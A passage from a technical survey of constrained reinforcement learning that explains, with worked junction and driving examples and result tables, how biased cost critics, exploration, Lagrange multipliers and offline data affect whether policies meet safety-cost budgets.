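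There is also a theoretical case for ignoring the correction. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) proves that an actor-critic algorithm with a separate table entry for each state and action can reach the optimal policy without it. The proof covers only reward, and the argument is weaker under a budget, because the best action at the junction can then depend on how often the agent gets there. If the budget is 0.2, an agent that takes the junction road 90% of the time can go fast on at most 74% of its visits, while one that takes it 10% of the time can always go fast.

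### Two-step targets

Some algorithms use several recorded steps in each target, which carries information back faster and relies less on the critic's own guesses. A two-step cost target is

c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² Σ π(a₂ | s₂) Q_c(s₂, a₂),

where c₀ is the cost of the action under evaluation and c₁ is the cost of the next action in the record. On the approach to the junction, c₁ is the cost of whatever the older policy did there. That policy went fast 20% of the time, so the target averages 0.06. A one-step target with the current policy's action would average 0.24.

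The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each record by

ρ = π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁),

where b is the behaviour policy. The weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for fast and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for slow, and the weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.24. The action under evaluation needs no weight because the estimate is about that action. The last state needs none either, as *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) points out, because the target already averages over the current policy's actions there.

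The correction makes the estimate noisier. A weighted target on the approach has a variance of 0.90, compared with 0.18 for fresh data from the current policy, so the same precision takes about five times as many episodes. The weights for successive actions are also multiplied together. A ten-step target has nine actions to correct, and if all nine were fast, the weight would be 4⁹ = 262,144.

In *SACn*, Łyskawa, Lewandowski and Wawrzyński (2025) measured such ratios while training soft actor-critic on five simulated robots. Except at the very start, well over half of the stored actions were less likely under the current policy than when the agent took them. A few ratios were too large to represent as 32-bit numbers.

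SACn therefore caps the weights, by default at the 75th percentile of all weights in the batch, which brings back some of the bias. In a batch of junction approaches with one-step and two-step targets, the cap would be 1, and the two-step part would average 0.15, which is below the budget. Including the one-step targets would raise the combined estimate to 0.214, still short of 0.24. SACn was built for reward, where it clearly improved results on three of the five robots.

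Uncorrected targets can also work well for reward. In roughly 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, Kleuker and colleagues found that a critic with uncorrected multi-step targets from the buffer did best on tasks with continuous actions. That critic also used larger batches and a different update schedule from the standard one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the old actions. It also does not show whether uncorrected targets are suitable for costs, where an estimate of 0.06 would make a policy with a cost of 0.24 appear well within budget.

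### The exploring policy has its own cost

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) introduced an exploration policy separate from the target policy and used only to collect data. The exploration policy starts from the target policy's average action and shifts it to increase an optimistic estimate of reward, within a limit on how far the two policies may differ.

The target policy and the exploring policy can have different safety costs. Suppose the target policy goes fast at the junction 60% of the time and the exploring policy 80% of the time, giving costs of 0.18 and 0.24. An exact critic for the target policy gives 0.18, so the algorithm may relax its multiplier even though the exploring policy, which collects the data, is over budget.

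ORAC, the algorithm in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applies this kind of exploration to safety costs. It shifts the action to increase a high estimate of reward minus a weighted low estimate of cost. The weight is

max{ 0, λ − (d − low cost estimate) }.

With λ = 1, the weight is 0.5 if the low estimate is 0.5 below the limit, and 1.5 if it is 0.5 above. The weight affects the direction of the shift but not its length, which follows a fixed schedule that falls to zero by the end of training.

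ORAC limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and its exploration is meant to keep a cautious agent from getting stuck. In a maze, a short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long route always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short route costs 4.7 on average, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20. WCSAC, the risk-averse method that ORAC extends, learned to take the long route in six of ten training runs, and ORAC did so in all ten. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, WCSAC learned the long route in three runs and ORAC in eight.

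The next table gives results for the finished policies on two navigation tasks and on CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Task, and share of worst episodes | Cost limit | Worst-case cost, WCSAC | Worst-case cost, ORAC | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 50% | 10 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Reach a goal, 25% | 10 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
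| Press buttons, 50% | 10 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Press buttons, 25% | 10 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| CityLearn, 5% | 720 | 699.7 | 702.8 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 |

ORAC met the limit in four of the five settings and WCSAC in two, but most differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. In the button task at the 50% level, making the exploration more optimistic about cost lowered the finished policy's worst-case cost from 14.3 to 9.6, though a further increase in optimism raised it to 10.3. An optimistic cost estimate can therefore be useful if it guides only exploration. All these figures are test costs, and according to the paper, ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

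### How COX-Q limits exploration

COX-Q, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also explores optimistically but aims to keep both training and test costs within the budget. When the predicted cost is within budget, the agent shifts its action towards higher reward. If the predicted cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm combines the reward and cost directions and removes any part of the shift that would raise the low estimate of the cost or reduce the high estimate of the reward.

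It then decides how far to go. Let r be the budget minus the critics' mean cost estimate, and s the predicted rise in cost per unit of shift:

- If s is negative, the agent takes the full step.
- If s is positive and r is at least zero, the step is the smaller of the full length and r / s.
- If s is positive and r is negative, the agent does not shift its action at all.

With a budget of 0.2, s = 0.1 and a full step length of 2, a predicted cost of 0.15 shrinks the step to (0.2 − 0.15) / 0.1 = 0.5. A predicted cost of 0.22 exceeds the budget, so the step shrinks to zero and the agent acts as the target policy would, with its ordinary noise.

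This check can pass at every step even when the exploring policy exceeds the budget, because the cost critic estimates the cost of following the target policy after the current action, while the agent keeps exploring. Suppose an episode has ten junctions, each with an expected cost of 0.015 under the target policy, and exploration adds 0.05 at each. At the first junction, the predicted total is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is just within budget, and later checks pass more easily because less of the episode remains. But the exploring policy's expected cost over the whole episode is 0.15 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.65.

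COX-Q has a second control that can catch such an excess. It averages the costs of recent steps in the buffer, which come from policies close to the current exploring policy. It reduces the maximum step length when that average is too high and raises the maximum again when the average is low enough. (The printed formula appears to have the sign reversed.) This control uses measured costs, so it still works when the critic is wrong, but it reacts slowly when costs are rare. If one step in 200 has a cost, 1,000 recent steps contain about five costs, give or take two.

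The critics in COX-Q predict a distribution of future costs instead of a single average. Each of five critics outputs 25 or 32 quantiles, which are levels that the total cost should stay below with given probabilities. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles, and can drop some of the lowest before computing the target. If the pooled values were 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, their mean would be 0.25, and dropping one zero would raise it to 0.33. The algorithm also uses the disagreement between critics to compute the high and low estimates for exploration.

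On four running robots with speed limits, COX-Q kept its training cost near or below the budget, and its test costs were soon close to zero. Li and colleagues give the episode budget as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. When they replaced COX-Q's exploration with ORAC's, training costs rose above the budget. Without any optimistic exploration, COX-Q still had higher returns than the other methods, so the quantile critics account for most of the gain in reward.

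### Rare costs in navigation

In navigation tasks, where obstacles are sparse, COX-Q performed about equally well with its own exploration rule, with ORAC's, and with neither. The directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so the rule for resolving conflicts rarely applied.

The larger problem was the early underestimation of cost, which Li and colleagues call the major bottleneck in tasks of this kind. The step-length rule cannot correct for it because it relies on the same critics. If the true cost is 0.25 and the critics predict 0.05, the rule calculates that there is room of 0.15 when there is none. The control based on recent costs can shrink the exploratory shift to zero, but the target policy's own cost is still too high because the actor learned from the same estimates. Li and colleagues suggest replaying informative steps more often so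 that the critics learn more from the few costs in the data.

### Training accidents and test accidents

The clearest comparison of the two costs comes from simulated driving. Li and colleagues trained each method for 512,000 steps and tested the finished policy in 2,000 episodes. The training columns count both collisions and departures from the road, but the test columns count only collisions. CPPO-PID is the on-policy baseline.

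| Method | Intersection, training | Intersection, test | T-junction, training | T-junction, test | Overtaking, training | Overtaking, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 739 | 23 | 1,675 | 36 | 1,544 | 186 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 1,794 | 21 | 1,665 | 99 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,755 | 33 | 1,965 | 55 | 1,570 | 194 |
| ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 3,837 | 28 | 3,215 | 97 |
| CPPO-PID | 4,969 | 183 | 5,513 | 195 | 3,697 | 331 |

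Each row comes from training with one random seed, so another seed could change the order. At the intersection, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions in 2,000 episodes could also be due to chance. The table uses Li and colleagues' own version of ORAC, which has the same quantile critics as COX-Q, so comparing ORAC with COX-Q is a comparison of exploration methods.

These runs also tested only part of COX-Q. The budget was 0.01 and each unsafe event added a cost of 10, so the agent exceeded the budget throughout training. Li and colleagues switched off the control based on recent costs because it would have stopped exploration entirely. They also did not drop any low cost quantiles.

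At the intersection, CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training, but COX-Q and ORAC had fewer collisions in the test. The training count covers every version of the policy, including its exploratory actions, while the test count covers only the final policy, run without the exploratory shift. CAL trains against a raised cost estimate and does not deliberately shift its actions to explore. ORAC had almost five times as many unsafe events in training as CAL and may have learned more about danger from them, but a single run is not enough to establish that.

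The on-policy baseline came last in both counts. Because it cannot reuse old data, it had learned less after the same number of steps and was still driving badly. At the intersection it had an unsafe event about every 25 seconds of simulated driving, while CAL went almost three minutes between events. Learning from fewer steps can therefore prevent accidents as well as save time, even though the critic has to use older data. But the number of steps is a poor measure of harm, because ORAC took as many steps as CAL and its exploration cancelled much of its advantage over the on-policy method.

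Which method is safer overall depends on where training takes place and how long the policy is used. COX-Q's 384 extra unsafe events at the intersection harm nobody in a simulator, but could harm people on real roads. Its finished policy had 14 collisions and departures from the road in 2,000 test episodes, while CAL's had 24. At those rates, COX-Q would need about 77,000 episodes of use to make up for its extra unsafe events in training, and ORAC would need about 1.1 million.

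## How a cost estimate steers training

A constrained algorithm uses its cost estimates to compare actions when it improves the policy, and to compare the policy's total cost with the budget when it sets the penalty on cost. An error in the estimates can leave the ranking of actions unchanged and still put the estimated total on the wrong side of the budget.

### Rankings and limits

Suppose three policies have true costs of 8, 12 and 14 under a budget of 10, and the critic underestimates each by 3. The estimates of 5, 9 and 11 are in the right order, but the policy that costs 12 now appears to be within budget. The same offset in the reward estimates would be harmless, because the agent has no fixed reward level to meet.

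Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive an identity that makes this precise. For any function f of the state, adding γf(s′) − f(s) to the signal at every step lowers every policy's discounted total by the same amount, the average of f over the starting states. Designers use this technique, called shaping, to give a learner earlier feedback on its reward without changing which policy is best. Applied to costs, with f = 3 in every starting state, shaping would turn totals of 8, 12 and 14 into 5, 9 and 11. The designer would have to lower the budget to 7 to exclude the same policies.

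A constant error in the critic's cost estimates has the same effect as changing the budget. If every estimate is 3 too low, a budget of 10 allows true costs of up to 13. Liu and colleagues cite this shift in the effective budget as their reason for trying to centre the critic on measured costs.

### How the multiplier responds

Most of the algorithms in this field turn the constrained problem into a search for a balance between the policy and the multiplier λ. They use the Lagrangian

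L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ].

The actor tries to increase L with λ held fixed. The budget d then adds only a constant, so it has no direct effect on the actor. It takes effect through the multiplier update,

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α (Ĵ_C − d) },

where Ĵ_C is the estimated cost of the policy and α is a step size.

Suppose the true cost is 12, the budget is 10, the estimate is 9 and α is 0.1. The update changes λ by 0.1 × (9 − 10) = −0.1, whereas using the true cost would change it by 0.1 × (12 − 10) = +0.2. The penalty on cost weakens even though the policy is over budget.

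If the cost limit is 10 and the estimate stays 3 too low, λ can settle at a positive value only when the estimate equals 10, which means the true cost is 13. A smaller step size only delays this outcome. Random errors with a mean of zero do less harm, because the upward and downward changes they cause in λ cancel over many updates. These changes don't fully cancel near λ = 0, because the update rule stops λ from going below zero.

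Even accurate costs don't guarantee a suitable λ during training. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With the standard multiplier update, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than λ could adjust. In tasks with a simpler robot, starting λ at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalty weights were also hard to choose. For the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very large costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

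Once the policy is within budget, the multiplier λ falls, reward regains influence, and the policy can exceed the limit again. Liu and colleagues add a second multiplier to dampen this cycle. For each sampled state, their method tries small random changes to the actor's action and looks for one with a lower estimated violation. The second multiplier grows whenever the search succeeds and otherwise stays constant, so the pressure towards safer actions doesn't weaken once the policy complies.

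The ordinary multiplier in this method, λ, responds to the estimated cost of the suggested actions, although the agent executes the actor's own actions. If the actor's actions have a cost of 12, the suggested actions have a cost of 9, and the budget is between the two, λ falls while the executed policy is over budget, and the second multiplier has to compensate. The combination worked well in tests. The table compares the mean episode costs of SAC-Lagrangian with and without the addition, over five training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

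| Task | Cost limit | SAC-Lagrangian | With the second multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 17.1 | 4.0 |
| Hopper | 15 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| Hopper | 5 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Walker | 25 | 27.1 | 1.5 |
| Walker | 15 | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| Walker | 5 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 25 | 21.3 | 12.6 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 15 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

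The added multiplier also raised the mean reward in all nine settings, so the agents did not lower their costs by doing less. But the final costs are far below the limits, which suggests that the method adds a safety margin as well as stability.

These averages can hide a single failed run. In a task with a running cheetah, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 195 with a standard deviation of 389. Those figures would result if four runs had almost no cost and one broke the speed limit on nearly every step.

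### Fresh costs, recent costs and the critic

An algorithm can compute Ĵ_C from new episodes, recent data in the buffer or the cost critic. Suppose the last four versions of the policy had true costs of 6, 8, 10 and 12, with the current version at 12.

New episodes of the current policy have an average cost of 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so on average they correctly push λ up. However, the estimate is noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and the algorithm averages ten episodes, their average falls below the budget in about 38% of updates. For an off-policy learner, having to wait for whole episodes to finish is a larger problem than the noise.

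*RBGA* (2026), which trains simulated robot hands, accepts this delay. It updates the critics and actor from a replay buffer, but updates λ only once after each round of data collection that includes completed episodes. It makes this update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates, at a learning rate of 0.001. While the cost stays on one side of the limit, λ therefore moves by about 0.001 per round, however far the cost is from the limit. At that rate, λ would need about 5,000 rounds to climb from its starting value of 0.001 to its cap of 5.

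If a buffer holds equal amounts of data from the four versions, its average cost is 9, which gives the same wrong step of −0.1 as before. If each version instead costs 2 less than the one before, the buffer average is 3 too high, so λ keeps rising until the true cost has dropped to 7. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this kind of overshoot in preliminary experiments that updated the multipliers very often, using large samples that included much data from older policies. Waiting for fresh data avoids the lag but slows learning, and using only a few fresh samples makes the estimate noisier.

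Old cost estimates are more useful if the algorithm adjusts them for later changes in the policy. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) sample new episodes of each policy and estimate both its cost and how that cost changes with the policy's parameters. For example, if an earlier policy cost 6, one parameter has since increased by 3, and each unit of increase adds about 2 to the cost, the adjusted estimate for the current policy is 12, plus a small positive quadratic term. The method keeps a running average of these estimates and uses it to solve a small constrained problem at each step, so it doesn't need to carry a multiplier from one step to the next. Under their theorem's conditions, the policies converge to a point where no small change improves the reward within the limit. This need not be the best policy, and earlier policies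 may break the limit.

Many off-policy algorithms update λ using the critic's output, which is available at every update and needs no new episodes. Errors in λ can then come from the critic's bias and from the mismatch between the states in the buffer and those the current policy visits. The critic may also estimate the cost of a different policy. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes a version of SAC-Lagrangian whose cost critic uses the minimising update. For the deployed policy in the junction example, this critic gives the correct 0.24 at the junction but 0 on the approach. If half the sampled states are junctions and half are approaches, the average is 0.12. With a budget of 0.2, λ would fall although the policy's true cost is 0.24 from either state. The paper treats the threshold as tunable, and lowering it could compensate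 for this error, but the reduction needed would change with the policy.

Updating λ from costs measured in fresh episodes partly protects against a bad critic. A constant offset in the critic then does no harm, because the actor uses only the differences between the critic's estimates for different actions. Errors in those differences are more serious. If the critic assigns the same cost to the fast and slow actions, raising λ cannot make the actor prefer the slow one.

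### Converting an episode limit

To compare an undiscounted episode limit with a critic's discounted estimates, Li and colleagues convert the limit for all the off-policy methods they test with

d = d_episode · (1 − γ^T) / ( T (1 − γ) ),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. With an episode limit of 10, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is about 1.0. Their simulated driving tasks have an episode limit of 0.01, at most 240 steps and γ = 0.975, which gives about 0.0017.

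The formula is exact if the expected cost is the same at every step. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on when the costs occur and which states the algorithm uses for the check. Measured from the start of an episode, a cost at step t has a weight of 0.99^t. The formula uses an average weight of 0.1, and every cost after about step 229 has a smaller weight than that.

If the algorithm instead averages over the buffer's states, a late cost counts more because the estimates for the states shortly before it also include it. The table compares the two checks, assuming an exact critic and a buffer that contains complete episodes of the current policy.

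| When the costs occur | Episode total (limit 10) | Estimate from the start (limit 1.0) | Average over all states (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, spread evenly | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 50 units, spread over the last 500 steps | 50 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 40 units, in the first 40 steps | 40 | 33.1 | 0.72 |
| 2 units, in the first 2 steps | 2 | 1.99 | 0.003 |

Checking the cost estimate at the start state accepts the policy with late costs, although its total cost is five times the limit, and rejects the policy with a total cost of only 2. Averaging the estimate over all states detects the late costs but misses 40 units of cost at the beginning, because few states come before them.

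Updating λ from measured episode totals avoids the conversion. But the actor would still learn from a discounted critic, so it would give little weight to a risk that an early decision creates hundreds of steps later.

### Predicting the next policy's cost

On-policy algorithms collect cost data from the current policy, but they need to estimate whether the next policy will meet the cost limit before switching to it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, predicts the next policy's cost from the current policy's data.

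The prediction uses the cost advantage, A_c^π(s, a) = Q_c^π(s, a) − V_c^π(s). This is the extra cost of taking action a once instead of acting as π would. For two policies π and π′, the exact difference in cost is

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_c^π(s, a) ], with states from π′ and actions from π′.

The algorithm has no data yet on which states π′ will visit, so CPO uses the states of the current policy π_k. It looks for the policy π with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

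J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_c^{π_k}(s, a) ] ≤ d, with states from π_k and actions from π.

It also caps the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, at δ.

In the fork and junction example from the previous section, suppose the current policy takes the junction road 10% of the time and goes fast on 20% of those visits, for a cost of 0.006 per episode. A proposed policy would take the road 90% of the time and go fast on 80% of visits. CPO's formula accounts for both changes in behaviour, but it assumes that the agent still reaches the junction in only 10% of episodes. It therefore predicts a cost of 0.072, while the true cost would be 0.216, which is over the budget of 0.2.

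The limit on KL divergence rules out such a large change. With δ = 0.01, the agent could raise the two probabilities to about 14% and 25%. The predicted cost would then be 0.0099 and the true cost 0.0105, so the error is only 6%.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the worst possible cost after an update is

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

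0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. With γ = 0.9 and the same δ and ε, the excess would be about 1.3. Keeping it to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 0.0000005 if ε stayed the same. In practice ε also shrinks as the policies become more alike, so the bound improves somewhat faster than calculated here.

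The theory also offers a stricter update, which adds a penalty for changing the policy and keeps the true cost within budget at every step. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. Their practical version uses a linear approximation of the constraint, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If the approximate problem has no solution, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

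"Constrained Policy Optimization" also adds a safety margin by raising the cost of states from which a learned model predicts danger within a fixed number of steps. In the paper's experiments, this margin almost cancelled the remaining errors, and CPO nearly met the true cost limit even without it. CPO also followed the limit more closely during training than the standard Lagrange multiplier method did. These results are much better evidence for CPO than the worst-case bound is.

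The bound assumes exact inputs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method to limits on the chance of a high cost, notes that its bounds and CPO's ignore errors in estimating costs and advantages from episodes. A constant offset in the cost values would cancel, since the advantage is a difference and the current policy's total comes from fresh episodes, but errors that vary between states and actions do not. Gao and colleagues measured consistent underestimation in CPO's critic.

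### Averaged policies and the final policy

Many convergence theorems for multiplier methods concern the average of all the policies produced during training. An engineer usually deploys only the last one.

At the junction, fast earns 4 more reward than slow and incurs 0.3 more safety cost, so the actor prefers fast when λ is below 4/0.3 (about 13.33) and slow when λ is above it. Suppose the actor always takes the action it prefers, the budget is 0.2 and the step size is 1. Going fast then raises λ by 0.1, and going slow lowers it by 0.2. Starting from λ = 13.3, the actor goes fast, then slow, then fast, which returns λ to 13.3, and the cycle repeats forever.

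Averaged over the cycle, the agent goes fast two-thirds of the time and its cost is exactly 0.2, but no policy in the cycle has that cost. If training stops at a random point, the final policy has a two-thirds chance of being the one that always goes fast, with a cost of 0.3. A better critic would not help, because every cost estimate in this example is already exact.

The algorithm in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) learns from a fixed dataset. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current multiplier, estimates that policy's costs by fitted Q evaluation and updates the multiplier. It returns a mixture of all the policies. To execute the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random and follows it for the whole episode, so the mixture's expected cost is the average of the individual policies' expected costs.

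The theorem of Le and colleagues guarantees that, with enough suitable data, the mixture approximately satisfies the constraint with high probability. The guarantee applies only to the mixture, so a single policy drawn from it may be well over budget. As printed, the bound on the excess also includes twice the largest possible cost of a single step, and raising the algorithm's limit on the multiplier does not remove this term. The term is probably a mistake, since Le and colleagues say that the constraint holds approximately when that limit is large enough.

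In tests on a grid of ice and holes, the mixture stayed within its cost limit, which was about 75% of the behaviour policy's cost. In a car-racing game with limits on braking and on distance from the lane's centre, the mixture exceeded the braking limit in the first few rounds and then met both limits.

Le and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a single policy can pick the one with the best estimated costs and performance. The theorem does not cover this choice, and choosing by estimates favours policies whose costs the algorithm has underestimated. At the junction, the only policy in the mixture that stays within budget always goes slow.

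Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because the constraint holds only on average over the random draw and the agent has to store every policy. They show that a standard multiplier method oscillates in a problem with two actions and no later states, much like the junction. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, found that such oscillation caused a standard method's final policy to violate its constraint.

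Fixing λ at its ideal value of 13.33 does not solve the problem, because fast and slow then have equal scores and the actor's objective does not favour the two-thirds mixture over always going fast. Both papers therefore add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to the objective. With a bonus of weight 0.5, the probability of going fast changes smoothly with λ and equals two-thirds at λ ≈ 12.2. A single policy can then have a cost of exactly 0.2, and λ can settle at 12.2 if its steps are small enough.

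The methods also pull λ slightly towards zero, with strength μ, to make it more stable. λ then stops changing when the cost exceeds the budget by μλ. With μ = 0.001, the final policy at the junction would cost about 0.212. Ding and colleagues prove that training with a slightly stricter budget can remove the remaining violation.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Ding and colleagues' regularised method needs 64 times as many updates to halve the error guaranteed for a single final policy. The fastest of Lu and colleagues' methods that update the policy once per multiplier update needs about 11 times as many. Ding and colleagues also analyse a faster method that uses predicted updates to damp the oscillation. Its proof requires every state to be a possible starting state, but Lu and colleagues' proof does not.

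The main theorems in both papers assume that λ responds to the exact cost of the current policy. If the cost estimate is consistently too low, the final policy can be stable but over budget.

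## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

An offline learner never runs the policy it is training, so it has to infer that policy's safety cost from records of other policies. Those records may lack actions that the new policy would take, and dangerous states may be much rarer in them than they would be if the new policy were run.

### Actions missing from the log

Suppose the log shows cars passing the junction at only two speeds, 10 and 20 km/h, with expected costs of 0.02 and 0.04. The cost critic is a neural network, so it also gives values for unlogged speeds such as 50 km/h. If it extrapolates linearly from the logged costs, its estimate for 50 km/h is 0.10, while the true cost could be 0.60. Under a budget of 0.2, driving at 50 km/h appears safe, and because faster driving earns more reward, training moves the actor towards it. An evaluation update then uses the 0.10 estimate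 to compute the expected cost of approaching the junction, so any error in it spreads to that earlier state.

An online agent would drive at 50 km/h, collide and revise its cost estimate. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot collect the data for this correction. Longer training doesn't help either, because it fits the costs at 10 and 20 km/h more closely but leaves the estimate at 50 km/h dependent on how the network extrapolates.

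Many methods penalise the learned policy for moving away from the behaviour policy as a precaution. This can conflict with the cost budget if the dataset mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, because a policy that stays close to the data also copies its unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict, but also high-reward steps that a careful policy could have used. Xu and colleagues tested a method with one multiplier for the cost budget and another for the distance from the data. The two multipliers rose alternately, and reward lost most of its influence on the policy.

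Closeness to the log also gives a weak guarantee. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, whose method also appears under the title *Don't Trade Off Safety*, prove that

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_b) + (c_max + γ ε_adv) · √(2 ε_dist) / (1 − γ)²,

where π_b is the behaviour policy, c_max is the largest one-step cost, ε_dist limits the KL divergence between the two policies in every state, and ε_adv is a cost-advantage term. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, ε_dist = 0.01 and ε_adv set to zero, the permitted excess is about 1,414, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Even with ε_dist = 0, the bound promises only the behaviour policy's cost, which may itself be over budget.

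### A critic of the behaviour policy

The simplest way to avoid guessed values in the critic's targets is to estimate the behaviour policy's cost. Every next action is then in the log, and the critic only averages recorded outcomes. On the approach to the original junction, however, this critic gives the logged policy's cost of 0.06 instead of the deployed policy's 0.24. A critic of the learned policy is meant to estimate the relevant cost, but its targets require values for the actions that policy would take next, including actions that are not in the log.

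A recent method uses a behaviour-policy critic in a limited role. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic on the target

c + γ_c V_c(s′),

where V_c(s′) is the average cost that followed state s′ in the log. The resulting Q_c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a once and then following the behaviour policy.

The paper's method, MoViL, does not compare this number with a budget. An imitation policy, trained on the highest-reward 20% of low-cost episodes, proposes an action. A separate safety network estimates the probability that the action causes no violation and leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe. If the estimate is at least 0.99, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it generates nine small variations on the proposed action and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest Q_c.

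To train the safety network, MoViL first identifies which states are safe. It starts with all states that are free of violations and repeatedly removes those from which fewer than about 10% of the logged actions lead to a remaining state. After 20 to 100 rounds, the remaining states are those with a long safe continuation that the log supports. In a test with a simulated car and a round obstacle, MoViL's safe set overlapped 99.3% with a numerical solution and wrongly included 0.4% of the unsafe states.

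To choose among ten similar actions, the critic only needs to rank them correctly, but assuming the wrong future policy can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose one candidate leads to the junction and another to a narrow bridge. If the behaviour policy's costs are 0.06 at the junction and 0.10 on the bridge, the critic ranks the junction as safer. If the deployed policy's costs are 0.24 and 0.05, the bridge is actually safer. Some candidates may also be missing from the log, and Q_c is again a guess for those. The fallback's chosen action does not have to pass the 0.99 test.

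An ablation on eight robot tasks suggests that the critic is useful only in this narrow role. When Wang and Zhang let it choose the action at every step, the average cost was lower than with pure imitation but higher than with the full method, and the reward dropped substantially. This may be because an agent that always follows the critic's ranking no longer behaves like the policy the critic evaluates.

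MoViL's average cost stayed within the limit of 10 per episode on all 17 tasks and was below 0.5 overall. The imitation policy alone also kept its average cost just within the limit on the eight robot tasks, and it earned more reward than the full method. Much of the compliance therefore comes from carefully selecting which episodes to imitate, while the safety check provides most of the remaining margin.

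### Raising the cost of unlogged actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the 2021 method of Xu and colleagues, evaluates the learned policy and deliberately assigns high costs to actions that the log lacks. It first trains a generative network on the log. An action counts as unlogged if the network encodes it far from where it encodes most recorded actions. The cost critic then minimises

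E[ (Q_c(s, a) − target)² ] − α · E[ Q_c(s, a_u) ],

where the first average covers recorded steps and a_u is an unlogged action that the current policy proposes. The second term pushes the values of those actions up, and the first holds logged actions near their targets. The weight α stops growing once the average value for unlogged actions exceeds 1.5 times the cost limit.

With a budget of 0.2, CPQ would raise the estimated cost of driving at 50 km/h from 0.10 to about 0.30. That is half the true cost of 0.60, so the raised estimate is not an upper bound. It only marks the action as over budget, and CPQ would also mark it that way if the true cost were 0.05.

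The CPQ paper calls the resulting critic "distorted". Its values for unlogged actions are likely to be too high, and the excess spreads to logged actions near the edge of the data. Using this critic with an ordinary multiplier worked poorly. CPQ therefore checks only whether Q_c is above the limit. If it is, CPQ counts the next action as worth 0 in the reward critic's update and does the same in the actor's objective. This works as a penalty because the method assumes non-negative rewards. With negative rewards, a value of 0 could make a forbidden action attractive.

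The theorem behind the cost increase does not cover actions that are completely absent. For a critic with a separate table entry for every action, each update raises the target by

(α / 2) · ν(a | s) / π_b(a | s),

where ν is the distribution of the penalised actions and π_b is the behaviour policy. With α = 0.1, an action that makes up half of ν and 1% of the log gets an increase of 2.5 at every update. If the action never occurs in the log, the formula divides by zero. The practical method avoids this only because the network is smooth and α stops growing.

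In the original tests, three simulated robots had to limit the torque on their joints. Half of the two million recorded steps came from an unsafe policy. CPQ kept its cost within the limit of 30 and earned more reward than the other methods. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because it misclassified logged actions as unlogged.

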